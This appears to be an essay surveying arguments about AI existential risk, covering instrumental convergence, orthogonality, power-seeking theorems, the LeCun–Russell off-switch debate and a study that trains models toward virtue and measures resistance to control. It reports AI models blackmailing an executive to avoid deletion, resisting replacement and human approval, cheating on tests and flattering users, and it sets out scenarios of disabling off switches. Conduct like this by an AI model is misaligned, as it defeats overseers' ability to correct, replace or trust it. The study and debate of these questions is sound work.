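In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. An AI that only wanted to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop and collect resources on the way.

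Gallow tests the thesis more formally by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia. He assigns a random number to each way the world might turn out, to represent how much she wants it. The numbers are independent of one another, and no outcome is favoured in advance. In any single choice between two options, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her more resources, because she might want what the other leads to.

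Random desires make some choices more likely than others when Sia makes several decisions in a row. Suppose she can change her desires now so that she will later choose prize A over prize B. If she keeps her present desires, she can still choose whichever prize she prefers. She is comparing one outcome, changing her desires and getting A, with the better of two others, keeping her desires and getting A or keeping them and getting B. If the values of the three outcomes come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so she will keep her desires two times out of three. For the same reason, she tends to prefer options that leave her more choices later. Gallow also finds that she tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance.

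Gallow does not think these tendencies make a catastrophe likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to choose either. A preference for more choices is also not the same as a preference for survival. If Sia could play Russian roulette and would get another decision each time she survived, she might be more likely to play than to take a safe option that ended the game. Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, though it contains "grains of truth".

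His argument works well against the claim that instrumental convergence holds for nearly any goal. It is less effective against a claim about the goals companies are likely to give AI, because companies do not choose goals at random. They want finished software, scientific discoveries or profits, and money, computing power and freedom from interruption do help with many such purposes. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also treats the strength of instrumental convergence as dependent on which goals superintelligent agents are likely to have. But anyone who replies this way gives up Bostrom's hope of predicting a system's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its goals. Companies will also try to choose goals that do not lead to disaster.

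The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler object specifically to the claim about keeping goals in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that instrumental rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to any of its goals. One reply to *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong is that people will probably build systems that prefer something like this:

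E[Σ V_t0(s_t)], summed over all later times t

Here s_t is the state of the world at time *t*, and V_t0 is the value the system gives that state by its present standards. A system that maximises this total has a reason to prevent changes to its goal, because they would affect later states of the world. The reply does not show that every rational agent must be like this, but the danger requires only that people build some that are.

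Bostrom's argument requires that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence might have. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin examines what it means to promote a goal. Putting up an umbrella, for example, promotes staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. He argues that neither of two philosophical accounts of promotion, one based on probability and one based on fit, supports Bostrom's claim. If he is right, Bostrom cannot rely on the ordinary idea that resources are useful. But someone predicting what a system will do could instead compare the expected utility of its options. That comparison might still favour acquiring resources in a particular case, but it would not be a general argument about almost all goals.

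### Wanting power and taking control

A system might want more power without wanting enough of it to threaten humanity. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), David Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

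Thorstad examines a theorem by Turner and colleagues that supporters of the argument often cite. Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation roughly as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might have. In a simple case, an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with two places where it can stay. If the rewards for these three outcomes are 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign them. Shutting down gets the highest reward in two of these, and one of the places in the room gets it in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind and conclude that optimal agents will tend to avoid being switched off.

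Even if they are right, an agent could avoid shutdown without trying to control humanity. Thorstad also objects that counting all possible rewards ignores the people who choose them. Designers who wanted an agent to accept shutdown could reward it highly for shutting down. In the hospital, they could add ward care to the system's reward once they noticed it was missing. This is a good objection to treating most conceivable rewards as the likely ones, but it does not address problems the designers fail to notice.

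For such cases, Thorstad proposes that the agent estimate the probability *p* that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by *p*. A plan worth 1,000 with a *p* of 0.01 would then count for 10 and lose to a plan worth 50 with a *p* of 0.99. The agent might still find plans that the estimate wrongly rated as acceptable, as models have done with imperfect rubrics. However, recognising that killing everyone would be a catastrophe is much easier than marking a medical answer, so an estimate that is unreliable on difficult questions could still rule out the worst plans.

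He also thinks such arguments describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand or respond to the reasons against doing so. Existing models can reproduce many human moral judgments. Defenders of the optimiser argument can answer that an AI may understand morality without caring about it. The hospital's system might predict exactly how many ward patients would die without nurses and still have no reason to prevent those deaths, since its reward depends only on *a*. Thorstad accepts that an AI might lack moral motivation, but he wants an argument that the lack would be severe enough for it to try to disempower humanity permanently, and the mathematics of instrumental convergence does not provide one.

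### From harm to catastrophe

The argument about incomplete goals can show a risk of serious harm without assuming that the system is powerful. A system that moved nurses off the wards could kill patients before anyone understood why. But it would control only one hospital, and the managers could put the nurses back once they noticed the deaths.

Thorstad sets out the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of what a catastrophe would require. By 2070, all of the following would have to be true:

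- Companies or governments can afford to build AI agents powerful enough to matter.
- They have strong incentives to do so.
- Agents with the right goals are much harder to build than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
- Some of the agents with the wrong goals seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
- This loss is an existential catastrophe.

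The evidence of models exploiting their tests bears mainly on the third claim, because it shows that a system can score well without doing what its designers wanted. It does not establish that any system will seek power over humanity or succeed in getting it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not establish this either. It shows that things can become arbitrarily bad, but it assumes a robot that can go on optimising forever and gives no indication of how long this would take. Whether people could stop such a system in time depends on its abilities and theirs, which the model does not include.

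METR did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. It thinks limited ability does more than good goals to prevent current models from causing a catastrophic loss of control, though it expects goals to matter more as abilities improve. METR found the model's cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the model misbehaving, which suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

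## Whether a mere calculator could threaten the species

In the optimiser argument, the system is flexible enough to defeat everyone who tries to stop it, yet it never questions its goal. Müller and Cannon doubt that one kind of intelligence could produce both traits.

### One word with two meanings

They reduce the usual argument to two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
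2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The argument concludes that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only because they read "intelligence" differently in each. People who expect AI to escape control usually imagine something like a human mind with more of every ability, which is general intelligence. The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom explains, is about instrumental intelligence. Combining the two premises is then a bit like arguing that no feather is dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark, when "light" means something different in each claim.

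The obvious remedy is to use one meaning throughout. The table shows what they think happens.

| Meaning of "intelligence" | AI would escape human control | Any intelligence can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Doubtful | True |
| General | True | Doubtful |

If intelligence is meant in the instrumental sense, it is unclear why the system would be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human, and they threaten nobody. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, not even what the pieces look like. In an example that Müller and Cannon take from Omohundro, a chess computer realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to win. To reach that conclusion, the computer must stop treating chess as only a matter of moves on a board.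 Müller and Cannon call this widening the *frame*, the range of things that count as relevant to a problem. In their comparison of a general with a foot soldier, only the general can do this. They see no reason why a machine that can widen the frame enough to think of seizing the power supply should not also consider whether winning at chess justifies such measures.

If "intelligence" has its general meaning, the orthogonality thesis is hard to defend. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder why, and stop. Anyone who thinks a superintelligence would not do the same has to say that it could not or would not reflect on its goals, that reflection would never change them, or that it would fail to act on its new goals. Müller and Cannon point out that people sometimes do reflect, change their goals and act accordingly, so a far greater intellect ought to be able to as well.

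Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't help, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for the instrumental part but not necessarily for the whole mind.

### The thoughts of a Go machine

To make the problem vivid, Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. The optimiser argument seems to allow it thoughts like these:

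- I could rob a bank and bribe my opponent to lose.
- I cannot win if someone turns me off.
- Dominating the world would improve my chances.
- So would killing all humans.

But it apparently cannot have these:

- Winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- World domination might cause suffering and violate people's rights.
- Some things are more important than my winning at Go.
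- Some goals are better than others.

They find it arbitrary to draw a line between the two lists. A machine that could plan a bank robbery but not work out that robberies frighten people would indeed be strange. But it is a fact that robberies frighten people, and a machine that manipulates people would have to know it. The claim that some things are more important than winning at Go is a value judgment, and a machine might know every relevant fact about suffering and still not accept it. The line between facts and value judgments is not arbitrary, though its exact position is open to dispute.

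The general has a similar limitation. She would lose a battle to win the war, but nothing in the example requires her to ask whether the war is worth winning. A machine could be just as flexible and still pursue no goal except winning at Go. Müller and Cannon are right that a dangerous system would need to think well beyond its immediate task, but that does not mean it would question its final goal.

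Their first premise is also stronger than the optimiser argument requires. An AI that *could* escape control would be worrying enough, and it would not have to surpass people at everything to do so. A system that wrote poor hymns might still be very good at breaking into computers.

Müller and Cannon concede that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very great, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny that this would be a case of superintelligence escaping control, and they think the problem of controlling it would look quite different. They also say that they may have missed a sound version of the argument, and that the stakes justify looking for one. So even if their dilemma succeeds, it does not justify putting an unreflective optimiser in charge of a power grid.

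### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) defends the argument by claiming that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goal, though he leaves open how often it would do so. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goal it settled on, since he uses "goal" to mean what an AI acts to achieve. He disagrees about whether thinking about the goal would lead it to change the goal.

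His reason is the one Bostrom gives for expecting a system to keep its goal. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, can only compare the two by the number of paperclips. It will change its goal only if:

E[paperclips | new goal] > E[paperclips | present goal]

Here E[...] is the number of paperclips the AI expects to result from each goal. An AI devoted to ecosystems would probably make fewer paperclips, so reflecting on its goal would not lead the paperclip AI to change it, however intelligent that AI is.

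Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash the paperclip maker unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it obeys, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, a Swedish mountain. The paperclip maker calculates that accepting the bargain will result in more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal without gaining any insight into the value of ecosystems.

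The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later admitted that there is "a bit of circularity" in this answer, because it assumes that a final goal can be fixed, which is part of the theory he is defending. Anyone could redescribe any change of heart in the same way. If a banker retrains as a nurse, someone can always say that she only ever wanted to be a banker until something better came along, but this would not have helped anyone predict that she would leave the bank.

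Comparing goals by how many paperclips they would produce also works best for a system with one clear final goal. A current model, whose tendencies may conflict, might have no single standard for judging a new goal. Häggström thinks people are in this position. They often don't know their final goals, so they try out different ones and are easily influenced. He regards this as confusion, not a sign of greater intelligence. A model trained on human writing might share that confusion, in which case its goals could change.

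An AI's goals would not necessarily improve as it reflects on them. Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that an AI's goal might shift during reflection and eventually settle at one of several resting points. If orthogonality holds, almost any goal could be a resting point, whereas if reason leads every mind to the same morality, there is only one. If there are a moderate number of resting points, engineers would have to find out which are good for humanity and start the system close to one of those. A moderate number seems at least as plausible as either extreme, since thoughtful people who spend their lives thinking about politics do not all end up in the same party.

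### Whether reason can criticise a final goal

Häggström also finds the word "accessible" ambiguous in the Go example. It could mean that the machine can consider a thought, or that it can conclude the thought is true. A superintelligence could consider any thought a human can. But a more intelligent mind finds some thoughts, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, harder to accept because they are false.

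Believing that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal, would stop a clever machine only if "bad" had a meaning that gave every rational being a reason to act, whatever it wanted. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", the claim is false and the machine will reject it. If "bad" means "breaks more of the Ten Commandments" or "leaves less pleasure and more suffering in the world", the machine may well agree and kill everyone anyway, because neither is among its goals.

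According to Häggström, this would require three things to be true together:

- there are objective moral truths (*moral realism*)
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (a form of *moral cognitivism*)
- any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (*moral internalism*).

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers disagree about all three. On the last, the Scottish philosopher David Hume held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire, so on his view the hospital's system could foresee patients' deaths and do nothing. But the German philosopher Immanuel Kant held that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of what is right and a stronger motivation to do it.

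A follower of Kant might say that a system that falsifies its hospital's waiting times while relying on every other hospital to report honestly is irrational, because it makes an exception for itself that it could not accept as a rule for everyone. A follower of Hume would answer that this is unfair but not an error, since the system achieves its goal. More computing power would not settle the disagreement, because they disagree about what counts as an error.

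Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right, because a system may be able to plan well without whatever makes a rational being care about morality. Intelligence would guarantee good behaviour only if Kant were right about everything that can plan well, not just about human beings.

Müller and Cannon consider whether defenders of the argument could rescue it by claiming that no goal is better than any other, which would leave a superintelligence nothing to discover by reflecting. They think anyone who claimed this would have to admit that human extinction is a "risk" only by their own ethics and might be a good outcome by someone else's, with no way to discuss who is right. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is sceptical of moral realism yet discusses ethics almost every day. His objection seems fair. Two doctors who doubt that there are objective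 moral truths can still argue usefully about a waiting-time target because they both care about patients, though the same argument might get nowhere with a machine that didn't care about them.

### Understanding a reason without acting on it

Another possible defense of the argument that AI threatens humanity is that a superintelligence might see what is right but have no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon compare this to weakness of will. They ask whether moral insight without motivation is possible. They also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all could exist, and whether it would be dangerous.

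But the machine in the argument is strongly motivated to win at Go. It lacks only moral motivation, and this need not resemble weakness of will. A smoker who wants to quit feels the force of the reasons but smokes anyway. A scholar of religion who can explain exactly why a text forbids pork, yet eats bacon, is not weak-willed, because he understands the reason as one that matters to believers. A machine might likewise understand the reasons against killing people as facts about what matters to humans.

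A Kantian may reply that cruelty is different from pork, and that nobody who really understood what is wrong with cruelty could be indifferent to it. Perhaps so, but then real understanding requires more than right answers, which are mostly what tests of moral competence measure. A machine's skill at predicting what people will condemn would not show that it has such understanding. Changing the definition of understanding would not make the machine safer either. If understanding includes being moved, a highly intelligent machine may lack it, and if it doesn't, the machine may understand and still behave badly.

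Häggström doubts the Moral Realism Tall Order but does not claim to have refuted it, so he treats it as uncertain. If *q* is the probability that it is true, and *c* is the probability of a catastrophe if it is false, the overall probability of a catastrophe is:

(1 − q) × c

With made-up values of 0.4 for *q* and 0.1 for *c*, the result is 0.06. Doubt about morality reduces the risk but removes it only if *q* is 1. This reasoning is correct, but the size of the risk depends heavily on *c*, and the debate about ethics provides no value for it.

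The formula also assumes that an AI guided by moral truth would spare humanity, but acting on that truth could itself make an AI dangerous. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point that if pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a superintelligence acting on this truth would have a reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom proposes a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it.

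### Training models to be virtuous

An AI could resist correction without such an exotic theory. People admire independence, self-respect and the courage to stand by one's convictions, but these traits could be alarming in a machine more powerful than humans. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) tests the effects of training existing models to have them.

The researchers wrote three constitutions of ten articles each. The "Virtuous" one draws on Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and requires the model to evaluate instructions rather than treat them as commands. The "Subordinate" one draws on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" and leaves all final goals to humans. The "Generic" one calls for helpful and harmless answers. To train a model, the researchers collected its answers to difficult prompts, such as a request for help with stealing a grandfather's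 wallet. An AI model criticised each answer using one constitution and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

They then tested the models in five ways:

- **Statements.** The model said whether it would endorse each of 779 statements, for example that it should get as much power as possible to achieve its goals.
- **Pressure.** In 50 conversations, a colleague pressed the model to give up a tool, a power or its freedom to act without approval. A judge scored its resistance from 1 to 10.
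- **Office decisions.** The model read emails announcing a decision that affected its work, such as a plan to replace it, in 30 combinations of organisation and decision. The score is the share of its responses that acted against the decision.
- **Dangerous requests.** Users asked for help with things like weapons, computer crime and misinformation.
- **Harmful orders.** In ten cases, an employer ordered something that the company's own expert had called unlawful or unsafe.

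The table shows results for models based on Qwen3.5-35B. One was trained only on helpful answers, without a constitution, and another was trained on one-line instructions such as "Be virtuous".

| Test | Helpful answers only | Virtuous | "Be virtuous" | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements: risky answers | 49.8% | 49.7% | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| Pressure: average resistance | 4.83 | 5.95 | Not tested | 3.85 |
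| Office decisions: acted against | 54.3% | 51.2% | 43.7% | 29.3% |
| Dangerous requests: complied | 11.1% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| Harmful orders: gave the authorisation | 17.5% | 8.5% | 8.7% | 63.0% |

Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because the virtuous model resists human control more than the subordinate one but is much harder to use for harm. Models built on Mistral-Large showed the same pattern.

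### What the virtue training changed

The title is stronger than this comparison supports. The virtuous model did about the same as the model trained only to be helpful on two of the three tests of resistance. With Mistral-Large, the virtuous model was less resistant than the helpful-only one. It gave risky answers to 51.1% of the statements, compared with 60.3%, and acted against 42.5% of the decisions, compared with 51.6%. So the gap between the virtuous and subordinate models seems to come mostly from obedience training making models more compliant, and much less from virtue making them rebellious.

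Two results do suggest that virtue training has an effect. One is the higher resistance under pressure. The other comes from Mistral-7B, a small model that the researchers had already trained on the Generic constitution. Further training on the Virtuous constitution raised its risky answers from 32.3% to 52.9%, while more Generic training left them at 36.6% and Subordinate training lowered them to 14.6%. Virtue training can evidently undo some of the deference that other training has produced.

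The tests also count much harmless behaviour as risky. An answer expressing a wish to be more creative counts as risky. An agent that politely emails its managers to ask them to reconsider counts as acting against their decision, just as one that blackmails them does. In the pressure test, the judge had to ignore whether the resistance was justified. Some of the resistance was certainly worrying. An agent reviewing legal documents for a law firm refused to accept human approval of its decisions and said it would ask for a way round the new system, which scored 9 out of 10. But the percentages do not distinguish sabotage from the behaviour of a conscientious employee who argues against a bad plan and then goes along with it.

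Part of the resistance came from the constitution's instruction that the model not let rewards or approval shape it. As a check on this, the model with one-line instructions acted against 43.7% of decisions, compared with 51.2% for the fully virtuous model, though the judge's instructions differed slightly in four of the 30 combinations. The subordinate model acted against only 29.3%, so the models' own idea of virtue allows more resistance than obedience training does. The model with no ethical training acted against 54.3%, more than any of the others.

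It is also doubtful how virtuous the models trained to be virtuous were. One of them, told to put practical results above ethical concerns, threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its deletion, which Aristotle would not have considered virtuous. The same model authorised the release of a drug with an unresolved safety warning in 48.3% of runs, and the virtue-trained version of Mistral-Large carried out 63.3% of harmful orders. These experiments show what happens when engineers train models on the language of virtue. They are weaker evidence about an AI with consistently good judgment, and weaker still about a superintelligent one.

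Del Pinal and colleagues explain that they measured traits that would give a very powerful AI more independence and more potential to control people, but did not measure its ultimate goals. Such an AI might let humanity flourish, but that would not be entirely up to humanity.

### Good judgment and accepting correction

An obedient system is only as safe as the people who give it orders. If managers told the subordinate model to keep patients in ambulances so that the clock would start later, it would probably comply more often than the virtuous model would. If a system relies on its own judgment instead, its safety depends on how good that judgment is.

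There are other possibilities, because a system can refuse to do harm without resisting correction. It could decline to authorise an unsafe drug, explain why, and still let its managers replace it. Results from the small Generic model suggest that training need not force a stark choice. Before further training, the model gave risky answers to 32.3% of the statements and complied with only 3.8% of dangerous requests. After virtue training on a thousand examples, it gave risky answers much more often and was no better at refusing dangerous requests, complying with 6.2%.

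Good judgment might even lead an AI to accept correction. A surgeon who trusts her skill still lets a nurse count the instruments before she closes the wound, because she knows that skilled surgeons make mistakes. A wise AI might reason the same way, particularly while people could not reliably check its values. It would argue with its managers when it thought they were wrong, but let them overrule it.

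Adding judgment to calculation would make some disasters less likely. A hospital AI that cared about ward patients, for example, would not strip the wards of nurses to improve a statistic. But it could still be wrong about what patients need, and capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it. An AI with slightly bad judgment and great confidence could sound much like one with good judgment until its managers tried to overrule it. If it refused to move nurses back to the emergency department, they would need their own evidence about the patients and a way to move the nurses without its consent.

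## The argument that AI systems are tools without goals

According to the tool argument, the managers would not need their system's consent to move nurses, because a system with no goals of its own has no reason to refuse. People mostly make this argument in newspapers, in interviews and on social media. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found hardly any scholarly publications that develop the sceptics' position rigorously. This may be why people who call AI "just a tool" can mean very different things.

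| Claim | What it denies | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| A drive to dominate comes from evolution, and intelligence alone does not produce one. | That intelligent machines will naturally want power | AI has functional goals, and some of them lead to harm. |
| Computers have no needs and care about nothing. | Desires | AI steers toward outcomes without caring about them. |
| Any goal belongs to the people who build and use the system. | That AI has goals of its own and, on a strict reading, that it has functional goals | People choose bad goals, or cannot stop what they have started. |
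| Engineers can build AI that informs people and leaves the acting to them. | That AI has to be an agent | Companies build agents anyway. |

Only the strict version of the claim that all goals belong to people denies that programs can have functional goals. Evidence that a program keeps steering toward an outcome would count against that version but not against the other claims.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

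The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that human intelligence is accompanied by a desire to beat rivals and gather resources because it was produced by natural selection, which is competitive. A machine with a different history need not have that desire.

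The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the same argument that year in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American. They compare intelligence to horns, which help an animal fight but do not make it want to. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. LeCun and Zador conclude that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

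This argument is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and wants to rule the world. But Bostrom could accept it, since his orthogonality thesis also implies that intelligence does not bring any particular goal with it. He worries that power would help a machine achieve some other goal. People have wiped out many animals without wanting to dominate them, as when a farmer drains a marsh to grow crops and the frogs there die.

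Pinker does not deny functional goals either. He explains purpose as control guided by the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state, which is how a thermostat works. On his account the hospital's system has a purpose, and the question is whether pursuing it could lead to the same behaviour that a drive for power would.

### Russell's coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange that followed when LeCun shared the article on Facebook. Stuart Russell replied by imagining a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Someone nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off that person. The robot needs neither hatred nor a survival instinct to press the button, because, as Russell pointed out, pressing it is the best plan however unlikely the person is to interfere.

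Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for the coffee, and the person will switch the robot off with probability *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1, so it presses whenever *p* is above zero.

Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. LeCun objected that designers would have to be very stupid not to include a safeguard. Both objections fit into the same calculation. If *r* is the probability that an attack backfires and the coffee never arrives, and *h* is a penalty that the designers attach to harming someone, the robot will press the button only if:

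1 − r − h > 1 − p, which is the same as r + h < p

With a 1% chance of interference, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop the robot even if nobody would retaliate, so LeCun is right that a simple safeguard would prevent this murder. But the penalty covers only what the designers thought of. A robot that could lock the kitchen door would harm nobody, avoid the penalty and still expect a reward of 1. Zador suggested that a robot powerful enough to wipe out humanity could instead put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

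LeCun also argued that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That is true of a single errand but not of a system that assigns hospital beds every night. He thought that even a superintelligent machine would be vulnerable to physical attack, since a virus can kill a person without being intelligent. If that failed, he said, people could build a second machine solely to stop the first. He expected the second machine to win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. A chess program does beat a general-purpose model at chess, but defending against an opponent that can choose how to attack is a broader task. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, understood Russell to be worried that the defending machines might also have the wrong goals.

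In the debate, LeCun, who worked at Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as ordinary correction of a mistake. Russell took it as proof that capable people had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of users. Both were right, and Facebook could correct the objective because its recommendation software did nothing to prevent the change. Russell's coffee robot argument is that more capable software might prevent it.

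LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that people must be able to update a machine's objectives. He and Russell still disagreed about how likely anyone was to accidentally build a system that was very powerful, had badly chosen objectives and was impossible to update. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk with everyone's lives.

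In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, an AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout complains that nobody in the thread saw what they should have been debating, which was how likely it is that seeking power is the best strategy for the objectives an AI will probably have, or that training produces power-seeking. The inequality above supports him, because whether the robot presses the button depends on *p*, *r* and *h*, and the inventor of a thought experiment can set these to anything.

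### Whether a clever machine could misread its instructions

Pinker also thinks the King Midas worry is self-refuting. It requires people who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it. It also requires an AI that can rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He considers balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker intends to be part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligence without them.

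Pinker's own distinction between intelligence and motivation weakens this answer. Working out what the hospital's managers intended requires only accurate beliefs, but doing what they intended also requires a goal, and Pinker insists that goals do not come with intelligence.

Pinker is more persuasive about testing. By his figures, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents in advanced societies have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, partly because engineers and governments studied accidents and changed designs. He expects the same habits to make AI safe. That is reasonable for faults that show up in small accidents first. These habits offer less protection against a system that behaves well until it controls enough to resist correction, because people might not get the chance to apply what they learn from the first serious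 accident.

Pinker adds that an AI without human cooperation would be a brain in a vat, unable to build its own processors or power supply. But people do cooperate, by connecting AI to email, booking systems and other computers so that it can work for them. His description of AI in 2019 as limited to problems that don't require stepwise reasoning is also out of date, since models now complete software tasks that take people hours.

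### Selection among AI systems

AI may not remain free of natural selection. If programs could copy themselves with variations, those hardest to delete would leave the most copies. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) compares such programs to pests and antibiotic-resistant bacteria, and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. Selection could then give AI the drive to survive that Pinker, LeCun and Zador think it lacks. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, reports that three biologists and AI scholars have warned of such "Evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

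Boudry and his colleague Simon Friederich are less alarmed. Defenders of their view compare AI to a domestic animal. According to an essay on the website Human Progress, designers, customers and regulators decide which models survive, and they mostly prefer friendly and cooperative ones. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

This is a strong reason to doubt that today's models are evolving into ruthless survivors, but a weaker reason to expect them to be harmless, because selective breeding also produces traits that breeders never wanted. People who liked flat faces bred pugs, and many pugs struggle to breathe. A company that selected models by customer approval might similarly end up with flattering ones, as the thumbs-up ratings for risky conversations with Claude suggest.

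### Computers that care about nothing

The American philosopher John Searle made a more radical objection. In a 1980 thought experiment, he imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for arranging the symbols. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the man does not understand a word. Searle thought that computers likewise manipulate symbols by rules without understanding them. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, he applied this to the fear of AI, arguing that a machine without consciousness could not set out to destroy humanity from malice.

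Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist, reached a similar conclusion by thinking about needs. A living thing has to keep itself alive, so food, warmth and company can matter to it. In Boden's view, a computer has no needs of its own, so nothing matters to it, and even a program that can beat a champion at Go doesn't care whether it wins.

Not everyone accepts that current AI systems lack goals. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) describes a talk at Davos in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari claimed that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. The article concludes that people fear desire in a machine more than intelligence, then asks whether a machine can want anything. If Searle and Boden are right, the agents Harari described behave as if they want to survive but have no desires.

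However, whether a machine has desires may matter little to the people it endangers. A heat-seeking missile has none, but it still turns when the plane turns, and the pilot is in no less danger. The optimiser argument requires only functional goals like the missile's, so a proof that computers have no desires would not refute it. Such a proof might even be worrying, because a machine without desires would have no concern for people.

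Defenders of Searle and Boden could answer that a missile is a poor model for an AI that takes over the world. A missile follows one kind of target that someone chose for it and doesn't try to gain control of anything else. A hungry animal keeps trying different ways to find food because its life depends on it, but a program without needs may pursue its goal only in conditions like those of its training, and give up or do something else in other conditions. If so, the absence of needs would make AI safer. But this is a prediction about how persistently machines pursue goals, so researchers can test it by observing their behavior, without first settling whether they have desires.

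### Goals that belong to people

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, thinks that talk of AI turning against humanity rests on three connected fallacies. In his view, people imagine that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's, attribute human-like goals, desires and motives for self-preservation to it, and overestimate what superior calculating intelligence could achieve. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduces an early version of his argument, which the *Journal of Cyber Policy* later published as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

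The second of these mistakes matters most here, because it is a reason to look for a person behind every supposed goal of a machine. Suppose the hospital's system sends patients to observation beds to stop the clock on their waiting times. A ministry set the target, a firm turned it into a reward, and managers switched the system on. Any of them could have chosen differently. On this view, saying that the system "wants" short waits is a figure of speech, and may help the ministry, the firm and the managers avoid blame.

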